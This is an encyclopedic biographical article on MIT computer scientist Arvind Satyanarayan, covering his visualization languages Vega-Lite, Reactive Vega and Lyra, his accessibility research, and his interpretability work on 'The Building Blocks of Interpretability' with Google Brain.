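# Arvind Satyanarayan: from visualization languages to interpretability research

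## Career from San Diego and Stanford to MIT

Arvind Satyanarayan is a computer scientist at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT), where he leads the Visualization Group in the Computer Science and Artificial Intelligence Laboratory (CSAIL). As a doctoral student at Stanford, he co-created Reactive Vega and Vega-Lite, two languages for making interactive charts that data scientists, companies and newsrooms have widely adopted. Since 2017 he has also worked on interpretability, which tries to make a machine learning model's inner workings or decisions understandable to people.

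His main field is human-computer interaction (HCI), the study and design of how people use computers. Reactive Vega and Vega-Lite are declarative languages, in which the user states what the result should be and the system determines how to compute it. To make a weather chart, for example, the user declares that temperature sets the height of each point, and the software creates the axes and converts degrees to pixels.

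Visualization skills are useful in research on neural networks because a trained network is a very large set of numbers that nobody wrote by hand. To understand it, people have to turn some of those numbers into something they can read, such as an image or an interactive diagram. Somebody has to choose which numbers to show, how much detail to give, and what a reader should be able to ask next. Visualization researchers regularly make these choices, and they learn from HCI to check with users whether the choices worked.

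### San Diego and Stanford

Satyanarayan came to the field through blogging software, writing plugins and tutorials for the platform Movable Type as a teenager, according to MIT News' September 2025 profile *A human-centered approach to data visualization*. At the University of California, San Diego, he took an introductory HCI class, which he liked because it was mostly a history of user interfaces, and began talking with the professor, James Hollan. He had not thought much about research before then. He spent the summer in Hollan's lab studying how people use wall-sized displays.

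He finished his bachelor's degree in computer science in 2011, then earned a master's (2014) and a PhD (2017) at Stanford, according to *Department of EECS announces 2022 Promotions* from his later employer, MIT's Department of Electrical Engineering and Computer Science (EECS). Before graduate school, he hesitated between programming languages and human-computer interaction (HCI). He chose HCI, but his thesis was still about programming languages, in this case for chart designers and data analysts.

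Stanford lists Maneesh Agrawala and Jeffrey Heer as the primary advisers for Satyanarayan's 2017 thesis, *The reactive vega stack*, and James Landay as a further adviser. Satyanarayan spent part of the doctorate at the University of Washington, working with its Interactive Data Lab. His first project with Heer was a drag-and-drop tool that let journalists design charts and the storytelling around them in newsrooms that could not afford a data department. Many elements of the thesis grew out of that project, including its concern with people who need custom graphics but do not want to program them. The thesis covers two languages, Reactive Vega and Vega-Lite, and Lyra, a design tool that produces statements in those languages as users drag and drop.

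Before he went to Google, Satyanarayan also had a spell outside the university, at the start-up Apropose.

### Google Brain and MIT

By December 2017 he was a postdoctoral researcher at Google Brain, then Google's deep learning research team, where he was using visualization to make deep learning models easier to interpret. That month, MIT News announced in *School of Engineering welcomes new faculty* that he would join EECS the following July. The 2018 article "The Building Blocks of Interpretability" came out of his stay at Google, which lasted about a year. He also became an editor of *Distill*, the online journal that published the article.

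Satyanarayan had 15 interviews for faculty posts in two months, the last of them at MIT. He remembers arriving exhausted and thinking that things were not going well, until the first day's conversations, when people wanted to know how his research connected to theirs. The department's writing centre offers his CV as a worked example for other candidates in the MIT Communication Lab's *Criteria for Success*.

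He started at MIT as an assistant professor in July 2018. MIT grants tenure separately from promotion to associate professor, so he became an associate professor without tenure on 1 July 2022 and, according to MIT EECS's *Department of EECS Announces Promotions*, received tenure on 1 July 2025. In between, he developed a course on interactive data visualization and society, which he teaches with colleagues from urban planning and media studies. Students learn to build charts and then apply the skill to a public problem. For two consecutive years, they worked on the cost of housing around Boston with a regional planning agency.

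On 1 September 2026 he began a year's sabbatical in France with ExSitu, an HCI team at Inria, the national computer science research institute. Inria has given him one of its International Chairs for 2026–2028, on the topic "Unlocking Malleable Interfaces with Structured Open Design Spaces". People can reshape a malleable interface for their own purposes, whereas most software has fixed screens and menus. He had interned with the same researchers in 2012 and 2016.

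### The MIT Visualization Group

After arriving at MIT, Satyanarayan built the Visualization Group, which studies "intelligence augmentation", the use of computers to extend what people can think and make. The group asks, "how can computation help amplify our cognition and creativity, while respecting our agency?" Agency means people's capacity to act, choose and interpret for themselves. The group calls visualization its petri dish for this question. The comparison is fair because a chart is a small, contained case of the problem. The computer summarizes and draws the data, but a person still has to decide what the picture means.

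In one line of work, on authoring languages, Satyanarayan continues his thesis and partly disputes it. Vega-Lite belongs to a family of tools that follow the grammar of graphics, which describes charts as combinations of parts (data, marks, scales, encodings) instead of a fixed list of chart types. The parts should in principle combine freely, but Josh Pollock and Satyanarayan pointed out in 2025 that most of these tools can't express even simple-looking designs such as mosaic and waffle charts, so designers must either wait for someone to add a purpose-built part or use lower-level code. Their answer, GoFish, is a language whose basic operations are visual relationships: even spacing, containment, and connection. Designers can nest these operations inside one another without limit. Bluefish, from 2024, applies a similar idea to diagrams.

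Researchers have theories about which visual properties suit which kinds of data, and software makers have built those theories into their products. There is little comparable theory for interaction, and the same gesture can do different things in different tools. Dragging across a chart, for example, may slide it, highlight some points or zoom in. MIT CSAIL's *Satyanarayan selected for NSF career award* describes his plan to develop a theory of interaction through crowdsourced experiments that vary the interaction technique, the data and the task, and measure speed, accuracy and the kind of thinking people do. In a smaller study from the MIT Visualization Group, Dylan Wootton and colleagues (2024) watched 13 professional data scientists explore two datasets. They found that interactive charts led, on average, to earlier and more complex insights about how variables relate than static charts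 did. The sample is too small to establish how large the advantage is or which interactions produce it.

Blind readers usually get a caption in place of a chart, sometimes with a link to the underlying table. Satyanarayan objects that whoever writes the caption has already interpreted the data, so a reader with a different question can't use the caption to answer it. His group works on alternatives with blind co-designers, chiefly Daniel Hajas, a researcher at University College London who lost his sight at 16.

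The clearest example is a chart that people can explore with the arrow keys. Screen readers, which speak on-screen text aloud, can normally read little of a chart. Jonathan Zong, Crystal Lee, Alan Lundgard and colleagues including Hajas and Satyanarayan rearranged the chart's contents into a hierarchy, as MIT News' *Making data visualization more accessible for blind and low-vision individuals* describes. The title is at the top, with elements such as the legend below it and finer detail further down. The up and down arrows move between levels, and the left and right arrows move among items on the same level, for instance from one scatterplot to its neighbour. At each stop, the screen reader speaks a description suited to that level. A second version adds a menu for jumping to important places in the chart.

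The team tested both versions and an accessible data table with 13 blind and visually impaired people. Participants said the new designs helped them find patterns faster and gain insights more easily than browsing the table, but they rated the table easiest to use. Hajas attributed this to familiarity. That is plausible, but comparing a new tool with one people use every day cannot show whether the new design is awkward or just unfamiliar. A later study also suggests that familiarity matters. The group let 13 blind and low-vision readers customize what the screen reader says and in what order, which made information easier to find and remember. However, the settings added complexity and most helped readers who already knew similar tools.

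In 2025, the group addressed another limit of the hierarchy. A tree captures which parts of a graphic contain others, but it can't easily represent an arrow that joins two boxes in different branches. In the system Benthic, Catherine Mei, Pollock and colleagues replaced the tree with a looser structure in which one element can belong to several groupings at once, so a reader can follow either containment or connection. Fifteen blind participants explored diagrams with Benthic, and the researchers found that it helped them understand each diagram's structure clearly. Other projects use touch or sound. Tactile Vega-Lite produces raised charts for reading by touch, with defaults for spacing, textures and braille. Umwelt gives equal weight to a chart, a text description and a rendering in sound, all generated from one model of the data, so that moving through the text also highlights the chart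 and filters the sound.

The group has also continued to work on captions. Tang, Boggust and Satyanarayan (2023) assembled 12,441 pairs of charts and captions in *VisText* to train models to write better ones. The captions describe how a chart is built, report key statistics, and point out trends and patterns, which automatic captions had tended to miss. The trained models did about as well as the best existing systems on standard measures, and *VisText* sorts their remaining mistakes into six broad kinds.

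**Charts as social artifacts.** One of the group's first graduate students was pursuing a doctorate in MIT's program in history, anthropology and the study of science and technology, and the anthropologist Graham Jones is a frequent co-author. They study how people use charts in public. During the Covid-19 pandemic, Lee, Jones, Satyanarayan and colleagues studied how coronavirus skeptics used orthodox data practices to promote unorthodox science online. The finding challenges the hope that better design or more data literacy will cure misinformation, since the skeptics already did much of what textbooks recommend.

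Two papers from 2025 further examine why readers accept or reject a chart. In interviews, Michelle Morgenstern, Amy Fox and colleagues found that people judge a chart's "vibes" by inferring from its design what sort of person or institution made it, and decide how to engage with it partly on that basis. The team's surveys indicated that these inferences are not limited to one social group or to readers who are bad with data. The inferences may also affect trust, but the evidence for this is descriptive and does not show that changing a chart's style would change how much people believe it.

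In its two remaining lines of research, the group studies how closely machine learning models' concepts match people's and develops new kinds of interface that mix formal structure with looser, more natural ways of expressing an idea. The Inria chair belongs with the interface work.

Six former members of Satyanarayan's group now hold faculty posts. Zong (University of Colorado Boulder), Harini Suresh (Brown) and Lee (MIT) were doctoral researchers in the group, and Fox (UC San Diego), Vineet Pandey (Utah) and Amber Horvath (University of Victoria) were postdocs. Angie Boggust, who worked on most of the group's interpretability papers, defended her thesis in May 2026 and became a research scientist in Apple's machine learning division. Pollock defended his thesis on the ideas behind GoFish in July 2026.

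### Honors

Satyanarayan has won awards for the technical and social sides of his work and for his teaching. His largest personal awards are the CAREER award, the US National Science Foundation's grant for early-career faculty, and the Sloan Research Fellowship, which is worth $75,000 over two years, according to MIT CSAIL. In the table, "by" marks awards for which MIT's notices give no exact year.

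| Year | Honor |
|---|---|
| 2013 | Best paper at CHI, the main HCI conference |
| 2016 | Best paper at InfoVis, the information visualization conference, for Vega-Lite |
| By 2017 | Google PhD Fellowship |
| 2020 | Kolokotrones Education Award, MIT EECS |
| 2021 | Seth J. Teller Award for Excellence, Inclusion, and Diversity, MIT EECS |
| 2021 | Best paper honorable mention at CHI, for the study of coronavirus skeptics' charts |
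| By 2022 | NSF CAREER award; Kavli Fellowship of the National Academy of Sciences |
| 2022 | Best paper honorable mention at EuroVis, for the keyboard-navigable charts |
| 2023 | Outstanding paper at ACL, the computational linguistics conference, for *VisText* |
| 2024 | Sloan Research Fellowship |
| By 2025 | Significant New Researcher Award of the IEEE's visualization committee |
| 2025 | Best paper honorable mention at IEEE VIS, for the survey study of chart "vibes" |

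## Doctoral work: Lyra, Reactive Vega and Vega-Lite

When Satyanarayan began his doctorate, programmers could use a declarative language to describe how a chart looked, but not how it responded to readers. A few tools offered ready-made interactions such as zooming. For anything else, programmers wrote event callbacks, functions that the browser runs each time a reader clicks, drags or presses a key.

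Callbacks complicate even a simple interaction such as a brush, a region that a reader drags out on a chart to highlight the points inside it. The programmer writes one callback for pressing the mouse button, one for moving the mouse and one for releasing the button. The chart should respond to movement only while the button is down, so the program has to store whether it is down, and all three callbacks have to keep that information correct. If dragging also slides the chart sideways, both interactions respond to the same gesture, and the programmer needs more code to turn one off. In *Declarative Interaction Design for Data Visualization* (2014), Satyanarayan, Wongsuphasawat and Heer called this "callback hell", a name programmers already used. They also pointed out that callbacks undo much of the benefit of a declarative language. The description alone no longer determines what the chart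 looks like, because any callback may have changed the chart.

Satyanarayan's thesis, *The reactive vega stack*, replaces callbacks with systems that build on one another. The foundation is Reactive Vega, a detailed language for describing how a chart looks and behaves. Vega-Lite is a much more concise language that a compiler translates into Vega, and the drawing tool Lyra generates statements in both. Both languages use JSON, a text format that programs can easily read and write, so an analyst can start a chart in a Jupyter notebook (a document that mixes code with its results), annotate it in Lyra, and publish it as Vega on a web page.

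### Wilkinson's grammar and Polaris

In *Vega-Lite* (2016), Satyanarayan, Moritz and colleagues traced the static half of these languages to two earlier sources. Leland Wilkinson set out the grammar of graphics in a 1999 book of that name. Polaris, by Chris Stolte, Diane Tang and Pat Hanrahan at Stanford, soon followed and became the commercial product Tableau, in which analysts drag data fields onto "shelves" for position, color and other properties. Vega-Lite takes its basic plots from both. An author lists encodings, the rules that map data fields to visual properties, and the software supplies sensible defaults for the rest.

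Wilkinson's grammar did not cover interaction, and Tableau handled common interaction techniques outside its grammar. Vega also began without interaction, and Kanit Wongsuphasawat and colleagues had already built a static Vega-Lite to power Voyager, a tool for browsing recommended charts. The 2016 paper added the interaction grammar and operators for combining charts by layering them, placing them side by side, splitting one by category, or repeating one for several variables.

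### Lyra

Lyra came before the work on interaction. Like Satyanarayan's first project with Heer, it reflected an interest in newsrooms, and the two interviewed journalists and designers before building it. *Authoring Narrative Visualizations with Ellipsis* (Satyanarayan and Heer, 2014), published the same year as Lyra, presented a tool for telling stories with charts. Award-winning journalists found it useful for prototyping.

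Suppose a designer wants a scatterplot of daily weather, with humidity on the horizontal axis and temperature on the vertical axis. In Lyra, the designer drags a plotting symbol onto the canvas, and Lyra creates one symbol for each row in the data. When the designer starts dragging the humidity field, shaded "drop zones" appear over the canvas, one for each property the field could control. If the designer drops the field on the zone for horizontal position, Lyra writes a Vega scale, a function that converts data values into pixels, and may add an axis.

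Satyanarayan and Heer (2014) explained in *Lyra* how users shaped this design. Early prototypes hid scales, so people could not make charts that needed a custom range. Another prototype opened a menu of scale types during each drag, but many users did not want to choose so early. Drop zones solved that problem by choosing for them. Some users then asked for a way to bypass the automatic choices, so Lyra applies its full set of defaults only when someone uses a drop zone. Designers who want different settings can set the properties in a side panel.

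Fifteen people tried the finished tool: six analysts or designers, five data journalists and four graduate students. After a ten-minute tutorial, all of them completed three charts. The median time was about a minute and a half for a bar chart and ten and a half minutes for a grid of small plots. One user took ten minutes to roughly reproduce a chart that had taken four to six hours in D3, a widely used JavaScript library. These results are encouraging for first-time users, but the participants copied known designs and no control group used another tool. Copying a chart is easier than inventing one, so the comparison with D3 probably overstates Lyra's advantage. Several participants found the blank canvas intimidating because they usually start by adapting an existing chart.

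Lyra made only static charts. The Lyra paper ended with the question of what the building blocks of interaction might be, if those of graphics are marks and scales. Reactive Vega and Vega-Lite provided an answer. Satyanarayan returned to Lyra at MIT with *Lyra 2* (Zong, Barnwal and colleagues, 2020), which lets designers add an interaction by demonstrating it, for example by dragging across the chart they are editing.

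### A brush in Vega-Lite

The weather scatterplot and its brush together take a few lines in Vega-Lite. This version uses the 2016 syntax; current releases use different keywords for the same structure.

```json
{
  "data": {"url": "weather.json"},
  "mark": "circle",
  "select": {
    "region": {"type": "interval", "project": {"channels": ["x"]}}
  },
  "encoding": {
    "x": {"field": "humidity", "type": "Q"},
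    "y": {"field": "temperature", "type": "Q"},
    "color": [
      {"if": "region", "field": "city", "type": "N"},
      {"value": "grey"}
    ]
  }
}
```

"Q" marks a quantity and "N" a set of named categories. The "select" entry defines a selection called "region", which holds a range along the horizontal axis. The color encoding uses this selection to color circles inside the region by city and all other circles grey.

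A selection formally has eight parts: its name, its type, a predicate (a test that each point passes or fails), whether it stores data values or visual properties, the input events that update it, a starting value, any transforms, and a rule for displays with several panels. The example gives only a name, a type and one transform, "project", which limits the brush to the horizontal direction. The compiler fills in the rest. It also chooses linear scales for humidity and temperature and distinct colors for the cities, and draws the rectangle that marks the brush.

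Small changes to the selection produce different interactions. With the type "point", a click highlights one day. If the author also projects that selection onto the city field, the same click highlights every day from that city. A "list" selection that responds to hovering works like a paintbrush. A selection can also control the limits of an axis, so that dragging pans the chart. Because panning and brushing both use dragging, an author who wants both can make the brush respond only when the reader holds the shift key. Satyanarayan and colleagues therefore saw interaction as a space of alternatives that a person or a program could explore by varying one property at a time. He later applied this idea to interfaces for interpreting neural networks.

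The approach also works across several charts. Wrapping the scatterplot in a "repeat" operator produces a scatterplot matrix, a grid that plots variables against each other. By default, the whole grid shares one brush. The chart's author can instead give each panel its own brush and highlight the points inside any of them ("union") or inside all of them ("intersect"). The compiler removes duplicated work before it produces the Vega version, so a four-by-four grid needs 8 scales, one for each row and column, instead of the 32 that a naive translation would create.

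### The same brush in Reactive Vega

The Vega-Lite compiler expands the selection into the constructs that Satyanarayan, Wongsuphasawat and Heer introduced in 2014. If the horizontal scale maps humidity of 0–100 percent to 0–400 pixels, a reader who drags from pixel 80 to pixel 200 selects humidity values from 20 to 50 percent.

1. An event stream collects the mouse movements that occur between pressing and releasing the button. Vega writes this stream as `[mousedown, mouseup] > mousemove`.
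2. Two signals, variables that update themselves when new events arrive, hold the ends of the drag. The start is 80, and the end changes with each movement until it reaches 200.
3. Scale inversion turns the pixels back into data. The scale multiplies humidity by 4, so its inverse divides by 4, which gives 20 and 50.
4. A predicate tests whether a day's humidity lies between 20 and 50.
5. A rule sets the color. A day at 35 percent passes the test and keeps its city's color, while a day at 65 percent turns grey.

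Scale inversion allows a brush on one chart to highlight points on another. If a second chart of the same days draws humidity across only 200 pixels, the range 20–50 percent covers pixels 40 to 100, and the second chart highlights the same days as the first. If Vega reused the original pixels, 80 to 200, the second chart would highlight days with humidity between 40 and 100 percent.

Vega-Lite also lets the reader move the finished brush. The compiler adds one signal for where the new drag begins and another for the distance moved. A drag of 40 pixels to the right adds 10 to both ends, so the selection becomes 30–60 and the colors update again.

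Reactive Vega determines the order of a chart's updates, so the person writing the chart doesn't have to specify it. It builds a dataflow graph, a network in which each node performs one operation, such as filtering rows or coloring circles, and passes any changes to the nodes that depend on it. A scheduler runs each node only after its inputs are up to date. Otherwise, the chart could briefly combine a new value with an old one.

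In the 2014 prototype, only user input could change over time, so a brush that affected a few rows might force Vega to recalculate the whole dataset. In *Reactive Vega* (2015), Satyanarayan, Russell and colleagues rebuilt the system so that data rows, drawn shapes and input events all travel through the dataflow graph as streams of changes. One of their examples fetches new stock prices every minute while the reader moves a reference date across the chart. The dataflow graph can also grow while the chart is running. For example, if a chart has one panel per city, Reactive Vega adds a branch when a new city appears in the data.

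### Benchmarks and example galleries

Satyanarayan and his colleagues compared Reactive Vega's speed with that of D3 and Vega 1.5, the last version without the new architecture. They used datasets of 100 to 100,000 rows and, for streaming charts, changed 1 percent of the rows at a time. Canvas and SVG in the table are two ways a browser can draw graphics.

| Streaming test | Reactive Vega against D3 | Reactive Vega against Vega 1.5 |
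|---|---|---|
| Parallel coordinates plot | 2 times faster | 4 times faster |
| Scatterplot and grid of small plots: first drawing | 1.7 times slower | 1.7 times slower |
| Scatterplot and grid of small plots: later updates | 1.9 times faster | About equal on Canvas, 2 times faster with SVG |

Reactive Vega starts slowly because it has to read the JSON and build the graph, but Satyanarayan and colleagues calculated that a single update makes up for the delay. On three interactive charts with up to 10,000 rows, Reactive Vega also ran more smoothly on average than hand-written callbacks in either of the other two systems. The gain was clearest when a brush affected only some of the points, because Reactive Vega processed just those rows, while Vega 1.5 redrew everything.

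These figures come from one laptop and one browser in 2015. They address the reasonable worry that a language more convenient for chart authors would produce slower charts for readers, but they don't measure whether the language is easier to use. In the 2014 paper, Satyanarayan and his coauthors assessed ease of use themselves, using a standard checklist for programming notations. They expected that interactions would be easier to change but that it would be harder to see which input events caused a given change on screen, and they thought the trade worthwhile.

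Satyanarayan and his coauthors evaluated Vega-Lite with a gallery of examples covering a published taxonomy of seven kinds of interaction, including selecting, filtering and changing the level of detail. The selection examples were about a tenth as long as their Vega equivalents. One interaction, adjusting colors by dragging a legend, could be written in Vega-Lite but did not run because Vega did not yet support interactive legends.

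A gallery is good evidence that a language can express many things, but weak evidence that other people will work out how to express them, since the language's designers chose and wrote every example. Later research suggests that the hidden machinery does cause problems for users. Petrlíková and Petricek, in *Formal Semantics and Type System for Vega Data Transformations*, describe Vega's exact rules as "subtle and poorly documented", which leads to confusing charts and error messages. Interviews conducted for *VegaProf*, a tool for finding what makes a Vega chart slow, showed that existing developer tools were poorly suited to the job. Neither finding shows that callbacks would have been better, but both match the drawback that the 2014 paper predicted.

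### Adoption and the project in 2026

Because a Vega chart is a JSON description, other software can generate it and websites can accept it without letting strangers write ordinary program code. Wikipedia, which has to be careful about security, had integrated Vega by 2015 to draw charts in articles. Most Python users encounter Vega-Lite through Altair, a library that turns short Python statements into Vega-Lite JSON and displays the charts in Jupyter notebooks, so they can make a brush without seeing any JSON.

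The Vega-Lite project is still active. According to the documentation for version 6.4.2, its development is led by members and alumni of the University of Washington's Interactive Data Lab, including all four people who wrote the 2016 paper. The organizers of GUGOG (2026), a workshop on visualization grammars, list Vega-Lite among the popular open-source grammars, along with ggplot2 and Observable Plot.

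A decade of use has also made Vega-Lite hard to extend, according to *Discussion with Arvind Satyanarayan*, a participant's account of a conversation after a 2026 talk. If a user specifies two positions and a color, Vega-Lite colors the points in a scatterplot, draws separate lines in a line chart, and often stacks the bars in a bar chart. Each choice is sensible, but anyone who adds a new kind of chart has to decide how it should work with color, stacking, averaging and every other feature. Satyanarayan said this had made contributing to Vega-Lite frustrating, and researchers often found it easier to invent a separate grammar.

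### Limits and GoFish

In the 2016 paper, Satyanarayan and his coauthors acknowledged that their language had limits. The compiler fixed some decisions before the reader saw the chart, so a selection could not change which field the chart grouped by. Chart designers also could not create a lasso, which selects points inside a freehand outline. Satyanarayan and his coauthors deliberately left out support for more specialized techniques because they preferred brevity to complete coverage.

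*Critical Reflections on Visualization Authoring Systems* (Satyanarayan, Lee and colleagues, 2019) compares Lyra with two similar drawing tools, Data Illustrator and Charticulator. The tools' builders met weekly for three months to compare their designs, and recreated the same newspaper graphic in each tool. They found that the tools strike different balances between expressivity (which charts people can make) and learnability (how hard it is to make them). For instance, Lyra offers all of Vega's scales but only ready-made shapes, whereas Data Illustrator lets designers draw their own. The builders doubted that a conventional user study could compare the tools fairly, since it could test only a small part of what each can do. Their comparison explains the designs well but doesn't establish which tool works best for whom. All three tools are also built for designers who already have a chart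 in mind and data in the right format, which leaves out much of the work of design.

GoFish, the MIT Visualization Group's 2025 language, responds to a more basic criticism, that most grammars in Vega-Lite's family can't express waffle or mosaic charts. A waffle chart is a grid of small squares, each standing for a fixed number of items. A mosaic chart divides a rectangle into tiles whose widths and heights both represent data. Pollock and Satyanarayan traced the problem to marks such as "bar", which combine a shape with one way of arranging it. Each new arrangement then needs a new mark, and the grammar gradually turns back into the list of chart types that Wilkinson wanted to escape.

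GoFish separates shapes from their arrangement. A designer who spaces rectangles evenly along a line gets a bar chart. Replacing each rectangle with a stack of smaller ones gives a stacked bar chart, and building each stack from rows of equal squares gives a waffle chart. Connecting the matching pieces of neighboring bars makes a ribbon chart. GoFish calculates the sizes at every level of nesting. If the built-in operations are not enough, the designer can insert ordinary JavaScript. Satyanarayan said in the 2026 conversation that the group does not yet know GoFish's limits, since Vega-Lite's became clear only after years of use.

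Huang and Kay (2026), in *Semantic Validity vs. Graphical Arrangement in Visualization Grammars*, call GoFish arguably the most graphically expressive grammar so far, but object that it leaves users to judge whether a chart makes statistical sense. Users can stack averages as easily as counts, even though stacking two cities' average temperatures of 10 and 20 degrees produces a meaningless total of 30. Huang and Kay argue that some older grammars are restrictive on purpose, because they tie each graphic to a valid statistic. That defense fits ggplot2 better than Vega-Lite. By their own account, statistics in Vega-Lite are computed before drawing begins, so statistical caution does not explain why it lacks waffle charts.

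GoFish also makes only static charts, so it can't yet be used to write the weather brush. Adding a brush would make the statistical problem worse. If a bar counts 30 days and the reader selects 12 of them, the highlighted part fills two-fifths of the bar. But if the bar shows an average temperature of 15 degrees and the selected days average 22, the highlighted part is taller than the bar itself.

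## Google Brain and Distill: the first interpretability work

Satyanarayan joined Google Brain as a visiting researcher in 2017 and worked with Chris Olah, a machine learning researcher best known for DeepDream, which turns a neural network's internal responses into psychedelic images. Their project began before Satyanarayan arrived, with the first demonstrations, which Alexander Mordvintsev built in 2015 and Olah generalized in early 2017.

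Olah, Satyanarayan and colleagues (2018) published *The Building Blocks of Interpretability* in the online journal *Distill* on 6 March 2018. They complained that machine learning researchers had invented powerful methods for analyzing networks but studied each method in isolation and presented the results in poor interfaces. HCI researchers, they wrote, built rich interfaces but had not engaged deeply with the new methods. The article combines several methods on one network, GoogLeNet, which sorts photographs into 1,000 classes. Its main example is a photograph of a Labrador retriever puppy next to a kitten.

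### Activation, feature visualization and attribution

GoogLeNet processes a photograph in layers. Each layer runs hundreds of detectors, or channels, at every position on a grid that covers the image. In the article, a "neuron" is one detector at one position, and its activation is the number it outputs. A layer's activations therefore form a block of numbers whose width and height correspond to places in the image and whose depth corresponds to channels.

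An activation measures how strongly a detector responds, but not what it responds to. Feature visualization helps researchers find that out. Software starts with random noise, calculates how to change each pixel to increase a chosen activation, makes a small change and repeats. Without constraints, this produces an image full of meaningless fine patterns, so researchers penalize fine noise and require the image to still strongly activate the detector when they shift, rotate or resize it.

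Collecting the photographs that most activate a detector is simpler than optimizing an image, but those photographs can mislead. Koop (2021), in *eXplainable Artificial Intelligence*, reproduces examples from an earlier article by Olah, Mordvintsev and Ludwig Schubert. In one, the top photographs for a detector show baseballs, but the optimized image suggests that it responds to stripes.

Attribution estimates how much an activation contributed to a result. Olah and Satyanarayan's team used a simple approximation:

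attribution = activation × (change in the class score per unit change in the activation)

Suppose a detector outputs 10, and raising that output by 1 would raise the score for "Labrador retriever" by 0.12. The detector's attribution is then 10 × 0.12, or 1.2. This is an approximation, because the score generally does not change in a straight line as the output changes.

### From one neuron to the whole image

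The first interface, the semantic dictionary, pairs each activation at one position with a feature visualization of its detector and sorts the pairs from strongest to weakest activation. Olah and Satyanarayan (2018) explained in their post announcing the article on Google's research blog that "neuron 538 fired a little bit" is of little use even to experts, but adding a picture lets them read it as "the floppy ear detector fired".

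The dictionary uses pictures because words lose detail. GoogLeNet has several floppy-ear detectors, which appear to differ in how droopy the ears are, how long they are and what surrounds them. Some detectors may respond to patterns that people recognize but have no name for, or would not recognize at all.

The next interface shows the whole photograph. For each position, the software generates one image for the full combination of active detectors and places it in a grid. Larger cells mark stronger activations. The grids show edges in early layers and recognizable ears and snouts in later ones.

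### Attribution by position and by channel

A saliency map is a heatmap of the pixels that most affected a classification. Olah and colleagues objected that a single pixel means little by itself, since changing the brightness of a dog photo alters the pixel's value but not the dog, and that the usual map covers only one class at a time. They therefore applied attribution to hidden layers, the layers between input and output, to see whether a feature such as a floppy ear at a given position mattered.

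For every position, they calculated attribution to all 1,000 classes, then compressed those values into a few colors on the activation grid. A reader who points at a cell can see which classes it supports and which positions in other layers are connected to it. In a late layer, mixed4d, the lower part of the dog's snout unexpectedly supported "tennis ball" and "Granny Smith apple", which a label such as "snout detector" would have hidden.

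Attribution by position combines the contributions of all the detectors at one place in the image, while attribution by channel combines one detector's contributions across the whole image. The article's opening diagram uses attribution by channel to compare "Labrador retriever" with "tiger cat". One leading dog channel contributes 1.22 to the Labrador score and −0.40 to the tiger cat score, so it favors the dog by about 1.6. Several floppy-ear detectors favor the dog, while pointy-ear detectors favor the cat. Pointing at a channel shows where in the photograph it was active.

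Showing every neuron would separate the detectors, which the position view combines, and the places, which the channel view combines. But mixed4d alone has 103,488 neurons, with 528 channels at each of 196 positions.

### From 528 channels to six groups

To make this manageable, the team used non-negative matrix factorization, a method that approximates a large table of numbers as the product of two smaller ones. For mixed4d, the large table has 196 rows, one per position, and 528 columns, one per channel. With six groups, the calculation is:

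(196 × 528 activations) ≈ (196 × 6 group locations) × (6 × 528 group ingredients)

The location table records how active each group is at each position, and the ingredient table records which channels make up each group. Together they hold 4,344 numbers instead of 103,488. "Non-negative" means neither table can contain a number below zero, so groups can't cancel each other out. This constraint makes the approximation less efficient, but in the team's experience it produced more meaningful groups.

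| GoogLeNet layer | Channels | Groups in the article's diagrams |
|---|---|---|
| mixed3b | 480 | Not grouped |
| mixed4a | 508 | 8 |
| mixed4b | 512 | Not grouped |
| mixed4c | 512 | Not grouped |
| mixed4d | 528 | 6 |

Each group gets its own feature visualization and attribution. For example, one of the six groups in mixed4d adds about 3.8 to the Labrador score and subtracts about 1.0 from the tiger cat score. The team also adjusted the factorization so that the eight groups in mixed4a would combine naturally into the six in mixed4d, though they were not confident that their method was the best one.

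Designers can also choose what the groups should preserve. Factorizing the activations summarizes what the network detected, while factorizing the attributions summarizes what caused its answer. Any such summary leaves something out. The groups also apply to only one image, so the method is a poor way to learn how the network behaves in general. *Exploring Neural Networks with Activation Atlases*, a 2019 follow-up in *Distill*, used the same visualizations to give an overview across many images. *Neuron-based explanations of neural networks sacrifice completeness and interpretability* (2020) recommended fitting a reduced set of components to activations from a large dataset.

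### A grammar of interfaces

The article treats all these interfaces as points in one design space. An interface consists of elements, and a designer describes each element by answering four questions:

- **Substrate:** Which layer does it show, and does it divide the layer into neurons, positions, channels or groups?
- **Content:** Does it show activations or attribution?
- **Style:** Does it use feature visualizations or ordinary charts?
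- **Operations:** Does it filter the content or carry it over to another layer?

A semantic dictionary shows the activations of individual neurons as feature visualizations. If the designer keeps the style but replaces neurons with groups, the result is the six-group summary. Four ways to divide a layer, two kinds of content and two styles give 16 basic elements for each layer, before any operations. A designer can go through them to find the ones nobody has built.

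Adding building blocks to the grammar expands the range of interfaces it can describe. Pang Wei Koh and Percy Liang had shown how to estimate which training examples most influenced a network's answer. If designers add training examples as a substrate, they can use the grammar to come up with interfaces that did not yet exist, such as one for finding the examples that most caused the floppy-ear detectors to respond.

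The approach closely resembles Vega-Lite, in which users find new interactions by varying one property at a time. Satyanarayan later presented the two projects side by side in a talk listed by Northeastern University. But Vega-Lite is a working language with a compiler, whereas the interpretability grammar is a diagram that helps designers think. Designers can use it to generate candidates, but it doesn't show which of them would help anyone, and the article includes no user study.

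### Satyanarayan's part

According to the article's list of contributions, Satyanarayan created most of the final interfaces, with design help from Shan Carter. He developed the idea of building blocks with Olah and Ian Johnson, and worked with Olah to turn it into a grammar and write the text. Others developed most of the underlying methods. Olah wrote most of the code for attribution and matrix factorization, and Olah, Mordvintsev and Schubert were the main developers of Lucid, the visualization library that Google released with the article. Katherine Ye made early prototypes for attribution by position, and Johnson built the diagram that connects groups across layers.

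The MIT Visualization Group's page for the article wrongly lists all seven authors as affiliated with MIT. Satyanarayan signed the Google announcement as a visiting researcher at Google Brain, four months before he started at MIT, and the article's acknowledgments thank Google Brain. After he moved to MIT, he hosted a talk by Olah, who was about to start an interpretability team at OpenAI, according to MIT CSAIL's *HCI Seminar*.

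### Cautions and later tests

Olah and colleagues called their interfaces speculative and devoted a section to whether people should trust them. They had chosen GoogLeNet because its neurons seemed unusually meaningful. Even so, they found "poly-semantic" neurons, which respond to unrelated things such as cats and cars, so a single picture of one would be misleading.

They also acknowledged evidence that attribution methods can be unreliable. If a score rises only when two detectors are both active, whichever is switched on last gets all the credit, so the result depends on the order. The team thought attribution was sound between neighboring layers, where the relationship is nearly linear. They also reported that it was more consistent for high-level features than for pixels, based on their experience with the tools rather than a measurement in the article.

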